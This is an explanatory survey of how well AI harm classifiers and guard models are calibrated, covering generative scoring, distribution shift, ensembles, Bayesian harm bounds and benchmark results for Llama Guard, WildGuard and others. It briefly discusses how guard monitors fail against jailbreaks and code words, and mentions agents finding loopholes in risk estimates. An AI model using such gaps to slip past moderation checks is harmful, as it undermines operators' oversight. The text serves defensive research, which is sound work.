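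Pretraining may reduce the amount of labelled data a discriminative classifier needs to overtake a generative one. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the two types at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the Stanford dataset, with 100 examples per label, the generative classifier was right 50.6% of the time and RoBERTa, a pretrained discriminative model, 49.3%. With 500, RoBERTa led by 75.9% to 60.6%. The comparison is uneven because the generative classifier used pretrained word embeddings but not a pretrained language model. But guard models are pretrained too, so an operator with several hundred labelled examples can't assume that a generative classifier would do better.

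Generative classification also takes more computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that computation grows in proportion to the number of labels. A classifier with a "safe" label and 13 categories of harm, for example, does 14 times the work of a single run. Kasa and colleagues point out that the runs can happen at the same time, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. LLaDA-Guard also needs a run for each random choice of hidden words, so eight choices and two labels would mean 16 runs. Training is slower as well. On the smallest collection, Yogatama and colleagues needed about two hours to train a good generative model and 20 minutes to train a discriminative one, mainly because the generative model has to predict every word from a large vocabulary.

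The pseudo-generative arrangement, with the label last, avoids the repeated runs but divides the probability of a text and its label differently:

label first: log p(label) + log p(text | label)

label last: log p(text) + log p(label | text)

A label-last model can therefore still recognise unfamiliar text, but it has no separate term for prevalence and does not measure how much each token favours one label over the other.

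### Two texts with the same score

Suppose a prompt of 50 tokens has a log-likelihood of −120 under "harmful" and −126 under "safe", and 1% of prompts are harmful. The difference of 6 means the prompt is about 400 times as probable among harmful prompts as among safe ones. The log-odds of the prevalence are log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. The log-odds of harm are therefore 6 − 4.6 = 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80.

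A second prompt of 50 tokens has log-likelihoods of −400 and −406. The difference is again 6, so the score is again 0.80. But the second prompt is far less probable under either label. Averaging over the labels according to their prevalence gives the log-probability of the text itself:

log p(text) = log [p(text | harmful) × p(harmful) + p(text | safe) × p(safe)]

The first prompt has a log-probability of −124.4 and the second has one of −404.4. The model typically gives the next token a probability of about 1 in 11 in the first prompt and about 1 in 3,000 in the second. The second prompt might be in a language that was rare in the training data, or an attacker might have disguised it with a code. The model was trained on little text like this, so there is less reason to trust the 6-point difference. An operator could compare each prompt's log-probability with those of ordinary prompts of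 the same length and send the lowest to a reviewer.

A discriminative classifier might also give both prompts 0.80, but it doesn't estimate how probable either prompt is. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares a generative model to someone fluent in two languages, who would notice that a Finnish text is in neither language.

Yogatama and colleagues tried this on AG News by training a generative model on three of its four topics. Articles on the missing topic tended to have a lower log p(text) than articles on the other three. They suggest using this to detect when the data have changed and the model needs updating. But a new kind of harmful request in ordinary, fluent English may not have a low log p(text), so the method could miss it.

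### Changing the prevalence and tracing the evidence

Because prevalence is a separate term in a generative classifier, an operator can change it without retraining. If 10% of prompts are harmful during an attack, the first prompt's score rises from 0.80 to 0.98. If only one in a thousand is harmful, the score falls to 0.29 instead. This helps only if the operator supplies a realistic figure. Ding and colleagues treated the labels as equally common, as does LLaDA-Guard. With that setting, the first prompt scores 0.998. An operator can also adjust a calibrated discriminative classifier by subtracting the log-odds of the training prevalence from its output and adding those of the new prevalence, but only if they know the training prevalence.

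A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so the evidence in a text can also be split into parts. The invented prompt below has about 50 tokens, and the log-likelihoods of its parts add up to those in the first example.

| Part of the prompt | Under "harmful" | Under "safe" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm writing a short story about a burglary in a quiet village. | −34 | −31 | −3 |
| Please tell me exactly which tools to bring, | −22 | −23 | +1 |
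| how to open my neighbour's back door without waking anyone, | −38 | −44 | +6 |
| and how to avoid leaving fingerprints on the window frame. | −26 | −28 | +2 |
| Total | −120 | −126 | +6 |

A reviewer can see that the mention of a story counts towards "safe" and that the neighbour's back door counts most towards "harmful". The numbers for each part are terms in the calculation, so they add up exactly to the difference behind the verdict. The reviewer cannot tell from them what would happen if the user deleted a part, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Without the first sentence, the request about the back door might have a different value.

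Supporters also claim that a generative classifier is less likely to rely on a single cue. Suppose one word predicts the label correctly 99% of the time. A discriminative classifier can reduce its average log loss to 0.06 using that word alone, so learning other cues can lower the loss only slightly. For a generative classifier, the word is only one of perhaps 50 tokens it must predict, and it can lower its loss further by learning how the label affects the others. Kasa and colleagues cite research in which generative classifiers tended to avoid such shortcuts.

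Accounting for the whole text can also make a harmless prompt look harmful because of its style. If the harmful training examples come from a forum with its own style, each token of a new prompt in that style might add 0.05 to the log-odds of "harmful". Over 200 tokens this adds up to 10, enough to give a harmless prompt a score above 0.99 even if only 1% of prompts are harmful.

Another claimed advantage of generative classifiers is that developers can add a category without retraining on the old ones. Yogatama and colleagues trained their networks on one label at a time, without returning to earlier examples. On the ten Yahoo topics, the discriminative network ended at 10% accuracy, no better than chance, because it learned to predict whichever label it had seen last. The shared generative network reached 68.5%, close to its 69.3% with ordinary training. A platform that keeps its old examples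 can avoid the problem by retraining a discriminative classifier on everything, but this takes longer.

The team also removed all labelled examples of one topic and gave the networks only a numerical code for the meaning of its name. The discriminative network never predicted the missing topic. The generative network found about 1% of the topic's texts. After the team retrained it on the texts it had assigned to the topic, it found 83% of the sports articles in AG News but only 0.4% of the health questions in Yahoo. Describing a new category of harm to a generative classifier therefore can't reliably replace labelled examples.

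### Counting the same evidence twice

The main objection to generative confidence is that a wrong model of the text can produce extreme scores even when the verdicts are good. Naive Bayes is the clearest example. Suppose "Molotov" and "cocktail" appear only together in the training data, and each is about 400 times as common in harmful prompts as in safe ones. After "Molotov", the word "cocktail" adds no information, but naive Bayes treats the words as independent and adds about 6 to the log-odds for each.

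The correct score at a prevalence of 1% is 0.80, as in the earlier example. Naive Bayes doubles the 6-point difference to 12, so the log-odds become 12 − 4.6 = 7.4 and the score becomes 0.999. One in five such prompts is safe, but the score implies fewer than one in a thousand. Both scores produce the label "harmful", so an accuracy test would not reveal the error. Repeated evidence of innocence pushes the score too close to zero.

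Logistic regression can avoid this by giving each of the two words a weight of 3. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) combines the two approaches in a method called Smart Bayes, which calculates the same log ratios as naive Bayes but feeds them into a logistic regression that can learn to give repeated evidence less weight. Dividing every difference by two would also correct the Molotov prompt, but it would wrongly lower a prompt with 6 points of evidence and no repetition from 0.80 to 0.17.

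Supporters of generative classifiers reply that a language model accounts for word order and context, so it should double-count much less evidence. After "Molotov", it may give "cocktail" a probability of 0.95 under both labels. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the second word adds nothing to the log-odds and the total difference stays at 6.

This reply holds if every predicted probability is correct, because the sum over tokens is then exact. But a real language model's predictions are slightly wrong, and if its errors favour the same label throughout a text, they add up as the text gets longer. Yogatama and colleagues found their generative LSTMs generally more accurate than naive Bayes and credit this to the LSTMs' ability to capture how words depend on each other, but higher accuracy does not show that the probabilities are correct.

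Some developers add a discriminative stage after generative training, which could correct for repeated evidence if its loss is suitable. Ding and colleagues compared several losses for this stage and made one they call infinilog their default. With two labels, this loss is the log-likelihood under the wrong label minus the log-likelihood under the right one. If a kind of text is harmful 70% of the time, a log-likelihood difference of d in favour of "harmful" gives an average loss of −0.7d + 0.3d = −0.4d. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so it pushes the classifier towards certainty even though the correct score is 0.7. Ordinary log loss, which the team also tested, is lowest at a score of 0.7.

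## The case for doubting any single confidence score

Recalibration and generative modelling both use old labelled texts to score new ones. Sceptics object that the link between a text and its label can change, and that nobody can detect such a change from the new texts alone. They accept that a classifier can be well calibrated on familiar data, but argue that neither a discriminative nor a generative classifier gives proof that its confidence is right on new data.

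### Two populations with identical texts

Suppose a new phrase spreads among a chatbot's users. In population A it is a line from a song, and 10% of the prompts that contain it are harmful. In population B it is a code word for a drug, and 90% of them are harmful. The populations are otherwise identical, and their users write the same prompts equally often. An operator who collects prompts without labelling them gets the same data in both cases, so collecting more will not show which population the prompts came from.

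A classifier receives only the text, so it gives a prompt the same score in both populations. If that score is s, it is wrong by |s − 0.1| in A and by |s − 0.9| in B. The two errors add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more.

| Score | Error in A | Error in B | Average log loss in A | Average log loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
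| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.08 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.5 is reasonable if you think populations A and B are equally likely, but it is off by 40 points in either case. If the classifier's scores vary with the rest of the prompt, their average still can't be accurate for both populations.

A generative classifier has the same problem. It may give prompts with the new phrase a low log p(text), but this value is the same in A and B, so we can't use it to tell whether the scores are too high or too low.

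Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this argument. Someone who knows the old distribution of texts and labels perfectly, and also the new distribution of texts, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new texts only if an assumption about the shift leaves only one possible p(label | text). Measuring a classifier's accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example for training, in which old labelled data and new unlabelled data are never enough to determine which of two features a classifier should rely on.

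### Assumptions that escape the argument

Either of two common assumptions leaves only one possible p(label | text). Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but each text keeps its old probability of being harmful. Under label shift, the share of harmful texts changes but harmful texts look the same as before, and so do safe ones. But both assumptions can fit the same unlabelled data.

Suppose half of the old prompts were harmful, and a certain phrase appeared in 40% of harmful prompts and 10% of safe ones, so it appeared in 25% of all prompts. That share now rises to 34%.

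| | Old prompts | New prompts under covariate shift | New prompts under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the phrase | 25% | 34% | 34% |
| Harmful, among prompts with the phrase | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Harmful, among prompts without it | 40% | 40% | 73% |
| Harmful, among all prompts | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that flags only the phrase | 65% | 67% | 50% |

The operator sees only the rise from 25% to 34%, which could mean that the classifier has become slightly more accurate or that it now does no better than a coin flip. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that if a method estimates accuracy correctly under one of these assumptions, it must get it wrong under the other.

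An operator who has good reason to assume label shift can use the estimator described in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023). On a tumour-identification task, the old data had five negative cases for every positive one, and the new data had up to four positive cases for every negative one. The estimates stayed reliable across this range, though they were least accurate with only 1,000 examples.

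*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists a weaker assumption, a limit on how much more common any combination of text and label can become. Suppose prompts with a certain phrase make up 1% of traffic both before and after a shift, and half of them used to be harmful. If no combination can become more than 1.5 times as common, harmful prompts with the phrase make up at most 0.75% of traffic, and so do safe ones. The true probability that a prompt with the phrase is harmful is then between 25% and 75%, which is useful to know but doesn't give the operator a single score.

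None of these assumptions covers a phrase that could not have appeared in the old data. Garg and colleagues define covariate shift so that every new text must be of a kind that could have occurred before. Label shift and the limit on combinations also rule out completely new texts. An operator therefore cannot rely on these assumptions when a new code word or jailbreak appears.

The argument concerns the worst case, and many shifts are milder. Garg and colleagues also tested a method that predicts accuracy from the share of new items whose confidence exceeds a threshold fitted on old labelled data. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text data. Many of the shifts tested, such as distortions of photographs, do not change the correct label. Moderation is harder because attackers look for texts that the classifier misjudges.

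### Uncertainty about the classifier itself

Sceptics suggest keeping several plausible models and checking where their scores differ, rather than giving up on probabilities. Suppose three models score two prompts as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical threat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with a new phrase | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

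The average scores are the same, but the spread of scores across models distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. The models all estimate that about half of satirical threats count as harmful (aleatoric uncertainty), but their scores for the new phrase vary because the training data did not establish what it means (epistemic uncertainty). An operator who sees the spread can send the new phrase to a reviewer.

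The simplest way to get several models is an ensemble. The developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the scores. Bayesian averaging instead weights each model m by its posterior, the probability that it is the right model given the data:

p(harmful | text, data) = Σ p(harmful | text, m) × p(m | data), summed over all models

A model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior (its weight before the data) times the probability it assigned to the data. If the three models start with equal weights and a reviewer labels one prompt containing the new phrase as harmful, their weights become proportional to 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. Dividing by the total gives 0.03, 0.33 and 0.63, and the average score for another prompt with that phrase rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Labelling a satirical threat would leave the weights and the average unchanged,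 because all three models assigned the same probability to the label.

Averaging the scores of an ensemble's members does not answer the two-populations argument, because the average is also a fixed score. An ensemble that gives the new phrase 0.50 is still wrong by 40 points in both population A and population B. The ensemble helps only because the operator can treat disagreement among its members as a warning.

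### The 2019 comparison of methods

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the classic test of whether such methods help when data change. They compared ordinary networks, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks and several approximations to Bayesian averaging. One approximation, dropout, averages many runs of a single network, with random parts switched off in each run. Another, stochastic variational inference, learns a range of plausible values for each weight and samples from it.

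The team trained each model on ordinary data and then tested it on data that differed more and more from the training set. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five levels of intensity. For text, they trained small LSTMs on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten other topics and on an unrelated collection of sentences. For online advertisements, the models predicted whether a user would click. The team used 37 million advertisement records and replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

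Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated scores on ordinary test images and under small shifts, but its ECE rose sharply under larger ones. On the altered advertising data, its Brier score was worse than with no recalibration. Ensembles performed best on most measures and usually remained best as the shift grew. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single image network did not help under medium or large shifts, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

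The best method depended on the task. Variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, but the team found it hard to train on larger tasks. On text, ensembles offered the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, and they were the only method that was consistently less confident on articles about new topics. However, none of the ten labels was correct for those articles, so this part of the test measured only whether confidence fell. In content moderation, a text with a new phrase does have a correct label, and the operator needs to know how likely each label is to be correct.

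These findings are a reason not to rely on a temperature fitted to old data, but they apply less directly to guard models. The networks in each 2019 ensemble started from different random weights, whereas guard models fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model start with the same knowledge of language, including its gaps, so they may disagree less when they are wrong. An ensemble of independently pretrained models would be more varied but would cost far more.

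### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

An operator can also ask for an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a best estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive such limits in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* for AI agents that propose actions, and the same reasoning applies to prompts. They compare the method to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any member gives can't be lower than the correct one, whereas a majority vote can be wrong. But a single member who wildly overestimates harm can block everything, so the method takes account of how plausible each theory is.

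Here, a theory fully describes how the data arise and gives the probability of harm in each situation. Suppose three theories remain after we observe some data.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Bayesian averaging multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and adds up the products, which gives 0.485. The first method of Bengio and colleagues picks the theory with the largest product, theory 2, and uses its probability of harm, 0.90, as the upper limit. The theorem behind this method assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. With enough examples, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. The chosen theory has the largest product, but its posterior is then no larger than the true theory's, so its probability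 of harm must be at least as high.

The theorem does not give the number of examples needed. If theory 3 were true, the limit of 0.90 would be too low until more data had moved theory 3 to the top.

The second method allows the data to change over time. It ranks the theories by posterior and divides each posterior by the sum of itself and all those ranked above it. It keeps the theories whose ratio is at least a chosen number α, and the limit is the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. The ratios here are 1, 0.33 and 0.10. With α = 0.2 the method keeps theories 1 and 2, for a limit of 0.90, and with α = 0.05 it keeps all three, for a limit of 0.95. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the limit holds at every moment and in every situation with probability at least 1 − δ.

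If the theories for populations A and B have similar priors, unlabelled prompts leave them with similar posteriors, so this method keeps both and sets the limit for the new phrase at 0.9. That upper limit is valid in either population. But an operator who blocks on it will also block the phrase in population A, where 90% of the prompts that contain it are safe.

### What the theorems assume and what blocks their use

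Both theorems require the true theory to be on a countable list of theories, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin. If the only two theories with a prior above zero are that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other, however many tosses are observed. In moderation, a true theory would have to describe how users and attackers will behave in future. The second method works on changing data only if some theory on the list already describes the change.

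The labels can mislead. Suppose one theory predicts which texts are harmful and another predicts which texts raters mark as harmful. Their predictions match until the raters make a mistake, and then the data favour the theory about the raters. Bengio and colleagues make this point about any process that records harm.

The test of these methods used a simulated gambling game in which the player chooses among ten actions and an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. The rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, few enough to calculate exactly how probable each one is given the observations (the posterior). The guardrails blocked any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a threshold.

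The second method rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it rejected few actions and the player often died. For values in between, it performed much like Bayesian averaging, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range. The limit often held for larger α too, but when an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

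Calculating the posterior is the main obstacle outside such games. Nobody can list every theory of how people write harmful prompts, let alone score each one against the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but they list that network's errors as an open problem. They also note that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate, as users who write jailbreaks already do with guard models. Other open problems include searching for the cautious theory fast enough and limiting how much harmless activity the method blocks.

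### Later work on Bayesian safety

Bengio and colleagues published the harm bound at a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2025. The idea also became part of the proposal for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system should keep several competing explanations of its data and favour simple ones that fit, because relying on one explanation makes predictions overconfident. LawZero, a non-profit developing Scientist AI, expects to use it as a guardrail for AI agents.

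*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account so far, describes a predictor trained to approximate the posterior probability that a statement is true. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so an article is recorded as something its author wrote. In moderation, "a rater called this prompt harmful" would be a different statement from "this prompt is harmful", which could help with mistaken labels.

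The paper also defines confident errors, such as a prediction above 0.9 when the exact posterior is below 0.8. It proves that such errors become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior. The posterior can also be wrong. The paper requires that the causes of future events were already at work in the past, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a particular danger.

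Its main safety theorem addresses a different worry, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or prompts written to deceive the predictor. These are the two main problems a harm classifier faces with a new jailbreak, so the theorem gives an operator little reason to trust the classifier's score in that case.

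### Shared blind spots and approximate posteriors

Supporters of the other two views accept that confidence can fail on new data but doubt that using several models solves the problem. They mainly object that models trained on the same texts make the same mistakes. If every training example used "garden supplies" in its ordinary sense, three models might score a harmful prompt that uses it as a code word at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Because the scores are so close, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

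Averaging several models' log-odds reduces only the error they don't share. Suppose each model's log-odds contain an error common to all the models plus an independent error of its own, each with mean zero and variance 1. A single model's total error then has a variance of 2, and averaging M models reduces this to 1 + 1/M, which is 1.2 for five models and 1.1 for ten, but never below 1. Unlike adding copies of the same model, using different training data or different kinds of model can reduce the shared error.

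Bayesian averaging would in principle cover the missing meaning, because it includes every model with a prior above zero, not only the few that training finds. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large language model. The sceptics' argument also applies to a neural network that approximates it, because that network can be overconfident on new texts like any other.

Supporters of recalibration also argue that an operator should pay for fresh labels before paying for ten copies of a guard model. A majority vote over five randomly chosen, correctly labelled prompts containing the new phrase would distinguish population A from population B about 99% of the time. But someone first has to notice that the phrase needs labelling, and disagreement within an ensemble or a low log p(text) can sometimes reveal this.

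## How well calibrated harm classifiers are on test data

Two large tests on labelled data both found poor calibration, but temperature scaling helped much more in one than in the other. In 2024 Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models on twelve public datasets and found that temperature scaling barely helped. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on a shared set of test items and found that it removed most of the error. Supporters of recalibration expect the larger improvement, because one fitted temperature should remove most of the error if guard models are simply overconfident.

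### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard (Defensive and Permissive), WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, MD-Judge, and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots. MD-Judge and the HarmBench classifiers judge only responses. The team computed ECE with 15 bins.

They regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and no guard model had an average below that. Averages on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard, and averages on responses ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. A single model's ECE also varied widely between datasets. For example, WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

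Most of the guard models gave the majority of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge gave less extreme scores, and Liu and colleagues do not count them as overconfident.

The Llama Guard models mostly erred by missing harmful content. On the prompts in WildGuardMix, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial requests, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.4% of the safe ones. With that dataset's proportions of harmful and safe prompts, about 22% of the prompts it passed were harmful, while 8% of those it flagged were safe. An operator therefore has more reason to trust its "unsafe" label than its "safe" label, even when the confidence is the same.

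### Test sets that contain only harmful prompts

Two of the seven prompt sets contain no safe prompts. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 handwritten harmful prompts, and HarmBench Prompt has 239. The ideal score on such a set is always 1, so ECE mostly measures how far the scores fall short of 1. A confident miss raises ECE the most, a hesitant but correct flag raises it a little, and false alarms cannot occur. A program that labelled every text harmful with confidence 1 would have an ECE of zero on these sets.

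The first Llama Guard missed half of the HarmBench prompts and had an ECE of 68.1% on them. Llama Guard 3 missed 2% and had an ECE of 8.8%. Differences this large dominate the averages. Without the two sets, WildGuard's average ECE rises from 14.4% to 18.1%, while the Permissive Aegis guard's falls from 22.0% to 15.5%, which puts it first. WildGuard's lead on prompts therefore reflects how rarely it misses obviously harmful requests more than how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

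### Jailbreaks and responses from different chatbots

Liu and colleagues tested guard models on 602 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, generated by automated attacks, and on the chatbots' responses. The average ECE was 50.8% on the prompts and 20.3% on the responses. They suggest the gap arises because jailbreaks change the prompt much more than the response. Prompt length does not explain the high ECE on prompts, since the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 68% on short jailbreaks, 77% on medium ones and 66% on long ones.

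WildGuard did best on these prompts, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was still 34.9%. Overconfidence alone does not easily explain both figures. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 34.9 points would have to come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, unless the F1 score and the ECE rest on different decision rules. Llama Guard 3 also had a higher ECE (13.9%) than error rate (9.6%) on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous and harmful prompts that resemble them. The ECE figures are good evidence that the scores are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they are always too high.

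Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% across chatbots. Liu and colleagues suspect that guard models do worse when trained on responses from a single chatbot. Averages over ten chatbots fit this, with 18.6% to 20.1% for WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers, which were trained on responses from many chatbots, and 24.8% to 31.7% for the Llama Guard and Aegis models. The results for individual chatbots are less certain, because each rests on only 33 to 69 responses, and Hu points out that ECE tends to come out too high on small samples.

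Nearly all the guard models had an expected calibration error close to zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both chatbots resisted the attacks and refused clearly, so their responses were easy to judge. A guard model can therefore look well calibrated because it was tested on responses from a safe chatbot.

### What guard models do with blank input

A blank text contains no evidence of harm, so a guard model's score for it shows how biased the model is towards one label. Liu and colleagues entered a single space as the prompt. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 3 gave it 90.5%, and the Defensive Aegis guard gave it 29.4%. When the prompt was the single word "unsafe", the first Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, although the word alone is not a harmful request. WildGuard's probability changed little and was 92.0%.

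A second test paired real prompts with a blank response, which should always be classified as safe because it cannot harm anyone. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 62.9% probability of being safe across 100 safe prompts, but only 16.4% across 100 harmful ones. The other two Llama Guard models showed the same pattern. When classifying a response, these models are still partly classifying the prompt, which could make them flag a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request.

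### Contextual and batch calibration

Contextual calibration uses the model's score for a blank input to correct all other scores, and it needs no labelled data. The operator divides each label's probability by the probability the model gave that label for the blank input, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1.

WildGuard's blank scores are 0.995 for "safe" and 0.005 for "unsafe". If it gives a prompt an "unsafe" score of 0.01, dividing each score by its blank score gives 0.01/0.005 = 2 for "unsafe" and 0.99/0.995 = 0.995 for "safe", so the corrected "unsafe" score is 2/2.995, or 0.67. This changes the prompt from almost certainly safe to probably harmful, which temperature scaling cannot do because it never moves a score across 0.5.

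The table separates the five prompt sets with both harmful and harmless prompts from the two with only harmful prompts. The figures are averages calculated from the results for each set.

| Guard model | Blank prompt: p(safe) | ECE on mixed sets, before → after | ECE on harmful-only sets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 19.7% → 17.8% | 50.4% → 45.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 20.7% → 22.0% | 28.4% → 14.9% |
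| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 19.2% → 19.9% | 8.2% → 4.3% |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 19.7% → 15.2% | 30.1% → 38.2% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 15.5% → 15.7% | 38.0% → 36.9% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 18.1% → 33.7% | 5.4% → 0.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works well on prompts, because it lowered the average ECE over all seven sets for every guard model except WildGuard. But on the mixed sets it helped only two of the six. If a guard model leans strongly towards "safe", the correction pushes every score towards "unsafe", which looks like an improvement when all the prompts are harmful. WildGuard is the clearest example, since its ECE after correction was nearly perfect on the harmful-only sets but almost twice the original on the others.

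When guard models classified responses, contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for only two of the nine models and raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues think the blank text this method uses is a poor substitute for a long exchange between a user and a chatbot.

Batch calibration replaces the blank text with a batch of real, unlabelled texts. The operator averages the model's probabilities over the batch and divides each text's probabilities by those averages. This treats any lean towards one label as a bias, as if the batch contained equal numbers of harmful and safe texts. If all the texts are in fact harmful, and the model correctly gives them an average "unsafe" score of 0.9, then a text with a score of 0.8 gets 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for "unsafe" and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected "unsafe" score of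 0.31, so a harmful text that the model had classified correctly is now labelled safe.

On SimpleSafetyTests, batch calibration raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Defensive Aegis guard from 9.7% to 43.0%. It also raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guard models. On responses, where the labels were more evenly mixed, it lowered the average ECE for five of nine models, by at most 3 points.

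Liu and colleagues also fitted a temperature for each guard model on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of nine guard models, by at most 3.3 points. On prompts, the largest improvement was 2.2 points, and Llama Guard 3 stayed at 16.1%.

### Six language models as moderators

*Safety-Flag* contains about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The items include jailbreak-style prompts, chatbot responses, offensive dialogue, statements about minority groups and descriptions of immoral acts. Hu kept the original labels and checked them by having two recent language models relabel 150 items. The models agreed closely with the original labels overall, but noticeably less on the items from Aegis.

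General-purpose models have no built-in safety verdict, so Hu asked each one to choose between A (flag the text) and B (do not flag it). A model's confidence comes from the probabilities of the two letters, just as a guard model's comes from the probabilities of its label words. All figures in the table are percentages except the temperature. The last column gives the error rate on the half of the items with the highest confidence.

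| Model | Accuracy | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling | Errors in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4 | 18.6 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5 | 15.1 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 40.3 | 10.2 | 19.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
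| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8 | 9.8 | 54.1 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 36.8 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 33.2 |

Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks. All six models were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B's temperature of 9.0 would reduce a confidence of 0.999 to 0.68. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model.

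### How OLMo combines a low ECE with many misses

OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but misses 54% of harmful items. It classifies 68% of items correctly, and its average confidence is about 80% if it is overconfident throughout. Llama-3.1-8B classifies 54% correctly, with an average confidence of about 90%. OLMo's ECE is lower because its confidence is lower, and its many misses raise its ECE only to the extent that its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

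Pooling harmful and benign items also hides part of the problem. OLMo's ECE is 12.7% overall, but 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones. This would be consistent with OLMo being overconfident by 31 points on harmful items and underconfident by 6 on benign ones, which averages to about 12 points of overconfidence. In each bin, benign items that OLMo correctly passes offset some of the harmful items that it passes by mistake. Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite pattern because it flags nearly everything, with an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones.

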